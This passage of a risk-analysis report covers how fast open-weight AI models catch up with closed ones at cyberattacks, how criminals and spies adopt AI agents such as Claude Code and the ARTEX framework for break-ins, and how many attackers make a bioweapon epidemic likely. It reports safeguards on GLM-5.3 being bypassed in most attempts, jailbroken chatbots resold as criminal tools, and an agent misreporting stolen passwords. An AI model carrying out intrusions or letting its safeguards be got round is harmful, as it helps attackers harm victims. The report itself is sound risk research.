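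The other tests required a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. In the main one, called The Last Ones, the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 computers and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this test. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had come out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The four-to-seven-month estimate therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

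The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. The table gives AISI's estimates, based mostly on the developers' advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. A network attempt is one that used 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes.

| Open-weight model and closed comparison | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open | Cost per network attempt, closed | Cost per network attempt, open |
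|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 | $85 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.28 | $85 | $1.19 |

A DeepSeek attempt at the network cost very little but didn't get far. The separate tasks allow a fairer comparison, and on those DeepSeek did the same work for about 1/45 of the price.

Kimi K3 shows that a model can be close to the frontier in general ability but much weaker at hacking. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on general ability, a smaller lag than for several other flagship models. When AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking, they gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser (CAISI, 2026). The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome, while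 Kimi K3 did this with none. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. As Pilz and colleagues point out, performance improves continuously while capabilities can appear abruptly, so a modest difference in general scores can mean complete failure on a hard task.

The choice of success threshold can affect the measured availability lag as much as the choice of test. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If the capability is defined as completing that attack at least once, the lag was under four months, from Mythos Preview in April to the planned publication of Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. If it is defined as completing the attack in most attempts, the lag had not ended, because only closed models could do that.

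By September, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They also got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but Epoch AI's experiments support their conclusion about exploits. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The same approach failed against Chrome.

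A model can have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview and still be less capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. In October 2026, that index rated GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot's next model was a much stronger hacker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

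| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company with antivirus software, attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: better defended, attacker starts outside | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10, reaching step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy: well secured, with no deliberate way in | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

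With so few attempts, these differences are too small to show that either model is better. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi never refused. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs, so if those cost about the same, each success would cost around $140 on average on the first network and $420 on the second.

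Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, a lag within AISI's July range. Moonshot at first offered it only as a service, then published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. A model that anyone could download therefore arrived nearly five months after Mythos 5.

On the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computing power in the later stages of training. In three months, extra training had turned a model that could rarely get through a weakly defended network into one that could sometimes get through a network with working antivirus software. Kimi K3's weights had been public for most of that time, so another organisation with enough computing power and expertise could have tried similar training without telling anyone.

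Closed frontier models had also advanced. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in early December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level of ability during 2027. The lag in months has stayed about the same, but each new open-weight model now has more dangerous skills.

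### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Moonshot says K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. A top gaming graphics card has 32, so running the model at home would take nearly fifty of them. Most users will rent computers or pay a company to run the model, which leaves records and gives that company a chance to notice an attack.

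Smaller models remove the need to rent a cluster of machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A capability may therefore reach organisations that can rent a cluster several months before it reaches an individual working entirely in private. The finding concerned general performance, so it may not hold for long network attacks, which require a model to keep track of many steps.

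### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Date | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (about 3 months) |
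| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | About 4.5 months |

Some of the variation between capabilities is real, because open-weight developers compete for customers who want help with programming and office work. They have less reason to improve a model's hacking or its understanding of flat-pack furniture.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out, and it grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag was 64 days by Raschka's count. By 3 December it was 93, though the model had not changed. If developers released an open-weight model every four months, each two months behind on arrival, the lag would swing between two and six months and average four. Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four-month average could both fit such a pattern.

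The lag on release day is a more useful guide to when a particular attack will become available, because the number of actors with the capability jumps that day. The average lag is better for judging how far behind open-weight models are on a typical day.

### What the measurements miss

All of these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public or when its developer announces it. Companies have usually had the model for some time by then. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, a gap of four months, which is as long as Epoch AI's average lag. None of the indexes count the time a company keeps its strongest model private, so the true availability lag, counted from the first model with the capability, is longer than the published figures.

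Open-weight models may also look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. This would make the real lag longer than the indexes suggest. Such tuning is less of a problem for AISI's simulated networks, which developers haven't seen.

Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Attackers have more time to write better instructions, connect the model to specialised hacking software or train it further, so an open-weight model may become more dangerous in the months after its release.

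Developers can also weaken a model on purpose, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. The lag would then reflect what the developer chose to publish as well as what it could build. Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

The estimates also depend on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, offered its larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier. Without Chinese releases, the lag on Raschka's index could have been almost twice as long.

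There is much less evidence about biological weapons capabilities. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, and general indexes don't measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier in general capability but much further behind at building exploits, so a model's general score could be just as misleading about its ability to help with biological weapons.

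## How far have criminals and spies adopted AI?

Attackers who can get a capable model still have to decide to use it. Evidence about whether they do comes mainly from underground forums, AI companies that catch people misusing their models, and agencies that investigate attacks. In the first half of 2025, most hackers who discussed AI on the forums were still experimenting. By mid-2026 many were using it for routine programming, and that autumn British and American agencies warned of a rise in break-ins that AI agents had largely carried out. At least one group of state-backed spies had used AI agents this way a year earlier.

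### What hackers said about AI in 2025

Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, to study how hackers discussed malicious uses of AI between January and July 2025. A search of the company's records returned 12,707 threads. The researchers reviewed a summary of each and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. The threads came from 21 forums, ranging from beginners' sites to communities that vet their members.

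In 39.9 percent of the threads about AI, nobody showed any knowledge beyond ordinary use of a chatbot. In 28.2 percent, participants could discuss the faults of particular features and suggest fixes, and in 31.9 percent they seemed able to design and run AI systems. These ratings describe whole threads, so one expert among a dozen beginners could raise a thread's rating.

Participants discussed mainstream products more than tools made for criminals. Legal products came up in 61 threads and criminal ones in 50, with these leading each group:

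| Legal product | Mentions | Criminal product | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | WormGPT | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | FraudGPT | 9 |
| Claude | 12 | DarkGPT | 8 |
| Grok | 11 | ChaosGPT, GhostGPT and SpamGPT | 3 each |

Hackers named 27 criminal products, but mentioned 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams, or as ordinary chatbots that someone had jailbroken and resold at a profit. Some sellers disappeared within months.

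Both kinds of legal model had drawbacks for the hackers. Closed models such as ChatGPT were more capable, but they refused some requests and their owners could see what users typed. Models that people could run on their own machines were more private and permissive, but users complained that they were too slow or too weak for serious work.

Doubts and worries made up 17.6 percent of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded. Half of these were about whether AI was useful, since forum members found that it wrote unreliable code and couldn't handle complicated tasks. Others complained that AI-written posts were filling the forums with rubbish, or feared that AI companies were passing information to the police. A few rejected the technology outright. In Rogers's terms, many of these hackers saw little relative advantage in AI. They were more hopeful about using it for fraud and other deception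 than for writing malware.

### Where does this put them on the adoption curve?

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", confined to a small core of innovators. On Rogers's curve, innovators are the first 2.5 percent of adopters, but the researchers didn't count adopters. They based their judgement on the tone and content of the discussions. The messages they analysed made up about 0.3 percent of the 692,333 posts in their initial pool, but that figure measures how much hackers talked about AI, not how many used it. Many of those who talked about it were sceptics, and others may have used it every day without mentioning it.

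The researchers excluded threads about fake sexual images, which came mainly from low-level forums, and threads about automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked like attempts to cheat other criminals. If fake images were among the first criminal uses to spread, as Rogers's attributes suggest, more criminals had adopted AI than the remaining threads indicate.

Forum posts have other weaknesses as evidence. Hackers have good reason to keep quiet about methods that work, and some of the posters were probably investigators or security researchers posing as hackers. The data also end in July 2025, before any model could complete the simulated network attacks that open-weight models completed in 2026.

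### A larger study, up to mid-2026

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by researchers linked to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, uses a much bigger archive and covers the forums for a year longer. The researchers searched more than 100 million posts for words connected with AI and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. They later extended the search to July 2026. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 of them closely.

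Excitement about criminal chatbots began soon after ChatGPT appeared and began to fade in early 2024. Hughes and colleagues found people asking for free access and speculating about the future, but no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with these tools. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Tricks for bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models became harder to find after late 2024, and most stopped working within days.

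AI was most useful to people who already knew how to program. They used it to check errors and write ordinary code, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets. Novices found it less useful than the ready-made attack scripts that circulate on forums, often for free. Adoption went furthest in trades that already relied on automation and needed large volumes of text or images, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

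Discussion of one of these uses, writing articles for spam websites, peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think this may reflect success, because people stopped asking for advice once the methods worked. If they are right, fewer threads can mean either that criminals have given up on a tool or that they have all learned to use it, so it is risky to infer adoption rates from forum posts alone.

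In January 2026, forum members began using Claude for programming in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate software developers. By then AI help with code had become normal on many of the forums. Members often announced finishing a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, which suggests that they lacked customers or a workable scheme more than they lacked code. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had caused major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

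Criminals are at different points on the adoption curve for different uses of AI. By mid-2026, AI-assisted programming had spread well beyond the innovators on these forums, while the use of agents to break into networks had hardly appeared there. However, the archive covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out closed groups and governments. Hughes and colleagues argue that a technique that worked well would normally have produced a visible market in tools and guides. This is reasonable for ordinary criminals, who make money by selling to each other, but not for spies, who have no reason to advertise.

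### Bigger numbers from security companies

Security companies report far more criminal activity involving AI than the academics do. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the firm Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions of criminal AI toolkits. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of attacks using AI nearly doubled in a year.

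Part of the difference may come from how people count. Dupont and colleagues checked the threads their search returned and kept only 1.3 percent, although they dropped some because they were outside the study's scope, not because they were irrelevant. A count of every message that mentions a tool could include advertisements, news stories and repeated copies of the same post.

Percentages of attacks are no easier to interpret. Dupont and colleagues describe a 2025 working paper from MIT's business school that attributed 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, to AI. Security professionals quickly debunked the claim. CBS News reported a similar figure a year later in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. An attack could be "linked" to AI because an AI agent broke into the network, which would show that criminals had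 adopted autonomous intrusion, or merely because somebody used a chatbot to translate the ransom note.

### What AI companies have caught

AI companies can see what people do with their models, which makes their reports better evidence of use than forum posts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in for a few important decisions.

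The spies had adopted Claude but didn't yet use it reliably. They got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Hughes and colleagues add that the group used AI to run common hacking tools on a larger scale rather than to invent new ones, and that critics of Anthropic's account suspected a high failure rate. A spy agency may still find such attacks worthwhile if each failed attempt takes few resources and one success in thirty yields valuable secrets.

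Anthropic's later cases cover a wider range of harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) links cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Basu (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that one operation with ties to Iran used Claude to help target American naval forces.

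Apart from one case of distillation, none of these operations used Anthropic's most capable models. Restricted access and safeguards may have kept attackers away from them. But the strongest models were also new, as Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only in April, and attackers may have found weaker ones good enough. Anthropic also can't report users it failed to notice.

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked notable cases over typical ones. Their reports can therefore show that someone has adopted a capability, but not how common adoption is. They are also poor evidence about the effective-use lag, because the company usually closes the accounts before anyone can see how much the users would have improved.

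### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The clearest recent example of criminals adopting AI for computer break-ins is their use of ARTEX, a free program. The user connects it to a language model and types a goal in ordinary language, and the model plans and carries out the intrusion. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the program's release to July 2026 and its first known malicious use to August. The developer, who said it was for authorised security tests, withdrew it on 8 October, but by then others had copied it and a paid version was available.

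Some attackers using AI stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and in some attacks they gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. The FBI also describes an attack through a backup service. In the version of the alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of the service's customers, though they may not have got into all of them.

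Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks and said the tools gave typical attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The tools did work quickly, search thoroughly and cost little to run. They also generated a lot of network activity that defenders could easily spot, so some of the rise may reflect that these attacks are more visible than a careful human's.

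On 5 December the FBI warned of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026). According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the work, and the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been.

Researchers can count copies of ARTEX whose control panels are visible on the internet, but those counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found 1,465 machines with visible panels in early November. ThreatRoundup repeats a count of 8,427 panels seen between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. Some panels belong to security researchers and legitimate testers, and the publicity in October probably attracted these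 users as well as criminals. Neither count includes attackers who hid their panels.

The sudden growth is consistent with a simpler tool bringing in many people at about the same time, but news of successful attacks could also have encouraged imitation. The counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a usable package seems to have mattered more than a new model. The spying case Anthropic reported had already shown, almost a year before criminals began using ARTEX, that a model could do most of the work of an intrusion.

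### How long were the lags?

These cases allow rough estimates of the adoption lag. The table also includes a case from the Cambridge archive, in which a forum member offered fake nude images for a dollar each in the second quarter of 2023. Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, had come out in August 2022.

| Use | Available | First documented malicious use | Adoption lag | Evidence of effective use |
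|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | April–June 2023 | At most 7–10 months | A seller was already quoting prices for batches of images |
| Spying with an AI agent | May 2025 (general release of Claude Code) | September 2025 | At most 4 months | A few successes among about 30 targets |
| Break-ins with ARTEX | July 2026 | August 2026 | At most 2 months | Large thefts of data by mid-November |

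Each lag runs to the first documented use, so the actual first use may have come earlier. The start dates are also debatable. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates ARTEX's release to August instead of July, which would shorten that lag. An app that made fake nude images of women had appeared in 2019. Spies could have tried a preview of Claude Code from February 2025, and counting from then would extend their lag to about seven months.

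The ARTEX figure depends most on the choice of start date, because it is measured from the release of a convenient program rather than from the first model capable of the work. After the espionage campaign in September 2025, ordinary criminals took about eleven months to begin using AI agents for break-ins on a scale that agencies noticed. That period includes both the availability lag and the adoption lag, because cheap models improved during it. It is probably the better figure for someone who has just seen a well-resourced group use a new capability and wants to know when others will follow.

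Effective use is harder to date. The image seller had apparently reached it by the time of the advertisement, if the offer was genuine. With ARTEX, attackers went from the first known misuse to a large theft of data in under four months. But nobody has published how many attempts failed, so a few successes don't prove that the typical user can rely on the tool. The spies hadn't reached reliable use when Anthropic stopped them, so the length of their effective-use lag is unknown.

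These lags are much shorter than the nine years Iowa farmers took, but the comparison overstates how quickly criminals adopt. The farmers' figure is an average across nearly everyone in two communities, while each lag here runs only to the earliest known user among an unknown number of potential ones. The table also leaves out the slowest cases, because it can't include capabilities that no attacker has been caught using.

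Spam and fake images spread before autonomous intrusion, which broadly fits the ratings based on Rogers's attributes, though models also gained these abilities in that order. The lags in the table show the opposite pattern, with intrusion taking the least time. They don't refute the ratings, because nobody has measured what share of suitable attackers adopted any of the three uses within a year.

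### Do old methods still pay, or do skilled groups hide?

One explanation for the slow start on the forums is that criminals were doing well enough without AI. In July, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that a skilled team with enough resources could already get into any organisation by traditional means. Saxe also pointed out that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. The supply of stolen passwords supports this explanation. Flashpoint counted 1.7 billion stolen login details from 7.4 million infected machines, according to Gibson, and a gang that can buy a working password has little need for an AI agent to find another way in.

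The events of the autumn weaken that explanation. No one has shown that passwords became harder to steal between July and September, yet attackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release, even though it exploited only familiar weaknesses. A new tool can therefore spread while old methods remain profitable, if it makes those methods cheaper or lets one person attack many targets at once. Profitable old methods better explain why established gangs didn't bother to build such a tool themselves.

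The other possibility is that skilled groups adopted AI quickly and nobody saw them. The spying case Anthropic detected shows that this can happen. The attackers used a commercial agent within four months of its general release, and the public learned of it only because the company was watching. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have left no record for a company to find. Investigators who examined attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly found cheap Chinese models, most often DeepSeek's Flash models, according to the FBI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have seen traffic to those models.

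Widespread hidden use should still leave traces among victims. If many criminal gangs had been using autonomous agents throughout 2025, investigators would probably have noticed more attacks that moved unusually fast or tried every possible route, well before the rise that the NCSC dates to September 2026. Use by a few careful spies is much harder to rule out, because they attack fewer targets and their victims may never find out.

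Different attackers probably adopted AI at different speeds. Some state-backed groups were using AI agents within months of their release, while ordinary criminals used AI for spam, images and routine code and waited for somebody else to make break-ins easy. Adoption by established gangs is the least certain, because they are skilled enough to build private tools but rarely discuss them in public. Computers that police seize or attackers leave exposed could provide better evidence than more forum posts, because they hold records of what the attackers did, though most of this evidence would come from careless attackers.

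## How many users does it take to make a capability dangerous?

Fraud does more damage as more criminals take it up, but one person could start a pandemic. For a harm like that, the beginning of the adoption curve matters most. Diffusion researchers have mostly studied the middle, because the first few buyers of a product such as a dishwasher have little effect. If 10,000 people wanted to cause an epidemic, ten of them would adopt a new capability within two weeks, assuming average Bass coefficients. The evidence suggests that very few people want to cause one.

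### Three shapes of harm

Losses from fraud rise roughly in proportion to the number of fraudsters. If each one steals $100,000 a year with AI's help, ten steal $1 million and 1,000 steal $100 million. The first ten therefore do little of the damage, most of which comes once the majority have adopted AI during the steep middle of the S-curve.

Break-ins may do limited harm until there are more of them than defenders can handle. Suppose a country's specialists can clean up after 300 break-ins a month and each attacker carries out one a month. Every victim gets help if there are 290 attackers, but with 400, a hundred victims a month have to wait, and the backlog reaches 600 after six months even if no more attackers join. If 10,000 potential attackers adopt along the average Bass curve, the 300th joins after about ten months. Doubling the number of specialists would delay the overload until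 about month 18. AI agents could bring it forward, because one person can run several at once. If each attacker managed ten break-ins a month, 30 attackers would be enough, and the 30th would join after about five weeks.

One successful attacker can do widespread harm with a contagious disease because it spreads by itself, which is one reason *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats biological weapons as a different class of threat. Software can spread by itself too. A single intelligence service was behind NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage. So how many users it takes to make network intrusion dangerous depends on whether they extort companies one at a time or release a worm.

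### The first adopters

The earliest adopters in the Bass model have almost nobody to imitate, so outside influence brings in nearly all of them. With the average coefficient for outside influence (p = 0.03), 10,000 potential users would initially adopt at a rate of 300 a year, or about one every 29 hours. By the end of the first year about 360 would have adopted, only 60 or so of them because of imitation.

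| Potential users | Coefficients | Time until ten have adopted | Adopters after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Average (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 12 days | 360 |
| 10,000 | Average p, no imitation (q = 0) | 12 days | 300 |
| 10,000 | 32 household products (p = 0.0076, q = 0.2759) | 47 days | 90 |
| 1,000 | Average | 4 months | 36 |
| 100 | Average | 2.3 years | 4 |

The results depend mainly on p and the number of potential users, and nobody knows either figure for criminals or terrorists. The average p comes from products that companies advertised, so it could be far too high for a tool that people hear about only on obscure forums, or too low for one that is widely covered in the news.

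### From adopters to a successful attack

Most attempts at something difficult fail, but enough attempts can make one success likely. If each of N attempts has an independent chance r of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − r)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^N

A hundred attempts with a 1 percent chance each give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Other values give very different answers:

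| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 360 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 97% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When the overall chance of success is small, it is close to r multiplied by N, so halving the number of attempts roughly halves the risk. When success is nearly certain, halving the attempts reduces the risk much less. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, going from 360 attempts to 180 lowers the overall chance only from 97 percent to 84 percent.

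The formula also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently. That is doubtful if they all rely on the same model, which may give them all the same bad advice, as happened to many novices in the laboratory trial. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model's method works, and that each attempt then has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Any single attempt still has a 1 percent chance, but a hundred attempts now have only a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success, because there is a 90 percent chance that the method fails for everyone.

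Many adopters would also give up. Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that of people who spend a month trying to make a biological weapon, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8 percent after a year. At that rate, fewer than 30 of the 360 adopters would spend a year on it.

### How many people would try?

Terrorists mostly use familiar weapons. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) report in *Breaking taboos* that 433 of 181,691 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2017, or 0.24 percent, involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment, used the same database and found that nearly half of attacks involved explosives and 32 percent involved firearms.

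Those figures leave out plots that never became attacks. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of events involving these unconventional weapons, including abandoned and foiled plots. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events in it between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the 284 used a biological agent, and all the biological attacks since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't pass from person to person. The 284 killed 546 people that researchers know of. Events have become less frequent since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

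It is harder to say how many groups have sought weapons that could kill on a large scale. One group can account for dozens of events in an incident database, and most of the recorded incidents didn't involve genuine weapons of mass destruction, according to *CBRN Terrorism*. Righetti cites a count of 14 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists were interested in biological weapons, including eight in which they acquired an agent. These numbers are so small that one newly discovered case would change them noticeably.

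Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already make a dangerous virus without being stopped (plausible range 23,000 to 405,000), yet no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Some would-be attackers abandon unconventional weapons for something easier. Of 32 plots that Binder lists as abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot instead. In 2016, for example, a couple living in Britain who had planned to use the poison ricin switched to a bomb.

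This may show that few people want such weapons, or only that most of those who want them expect to fail. Dass, who studied Al Qaeda and Islamic State, attributes their limited success mainly to a lack of technical skill and difficulty getting materials. If that is the main reason, AI could lead more of the people who want such weapons to try to make them. But Righetti says both groups also steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax. A contagious disease would have endangered the groups' own supporters, whereas someone acting alone may have fewer people to protect.

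The public record probably misses attempts too. It contains about eight ricin cases in the United States this century, while some experts Righetti interviewed thought the true number was more than ten a year. The rate of attempts can also rise quickly, because one well-publicised attack may inspire others. Imitation hardly affects the first few adopters in the Bass model, but it could matter a great deal after the first successful attack.

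Righetti models attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The "with AI" column assumes a future system that raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus, and also helps them plan an attack.

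| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Science graduates who would try, per million per year | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (plausible range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newly able people are not specialists, and Righetti thinks specialists are more likely to try. The rate for science graduates doubles because an easier task should tempt more people.

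If these rates apply to everyone in the model, whether or not they have the ability to succeed, about three people in the world try each year without AI and about five with it. Dividing the annual risk by those numbers gives each attempt roughly a 0.06 percent chance of causing an epidemic without AI and 0.2 percent with it. If 360 people tried in a year, as in the Bass calculation, and each had a 0.2 percent chance, the chance of an epidemic would be about 50 percent. With five people, it would be about 1 percent. The number of people who want to cause an epidemic therefore affects the answer far more than the shape of the adoption curve does, and it is also the hardest number for researchers to estimate.

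### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice surveyed experts about the risk of a large human-caused epidemic. In the first survey, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. For the second, the institute recruited 77 people before the results of the novice laboratory trial were released, and questioned 65 of them again afterwards. The table gives the median forecasts for 2028. The first survey covered epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

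| Survey | Assumption | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First (experts only) | None | 0.3% |
| First (experts only) | AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% |
| First (experts only) | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First (experts only) | The same, with strong safeguards on AI and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |
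| Second | None, before the trial results | 0.3% |
| Second | None, after the trial results | 0.2% |
| Second | A later trial finds that 25% of novices with AI succeed, against 5% without | 0.7% |
| Second | A later trial finds that 50% of novices succeed | 1.3% |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 3 percent if the annual risk stayed at 0.3 percent, and 14 percent if it stayed at 1.5 percent.

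Most people in the first survey thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The second survey took place after that, and its median risk was still 0.3 percent, below the 1.5 percent that the first survey's forecasts would imply. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters may take a test result less seriously once a model has achieved it and no disaster has followed.

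Individual forecasts in the second survey also varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 percent or lower, and another quarter at 1 percent or higher. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. It would take centuries of observation to tell a 0.3 percent annual risk from a 0.1 percent one.

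*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 above 10 percent, even with practical measures to reduce the risk. This estimate is much more worrying than the biology forecasts, but it doesn't directly contradict them. It covers five years and every kind of weapon, and a financial loss of $100 billion, equal to ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya, counts as a catastrophe.

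### When an agent replaces a team

The need for an organisation has probably limited the number of attempts. Formal groups were behind 64 percent of the events Binder counted, and individuals were behind 14 percent. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key* describes statistical research that found larger organisations and those with allies were more likely to pursue unconventional weapons, and inexperienced ones were less likely to use them.

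Recruits bring skills and money, but any of them may refuse, quarrel or talk to the police. Righetti cites research in which lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. Some of the lone attackers may have done very little in that time, which could explain part of the difference.

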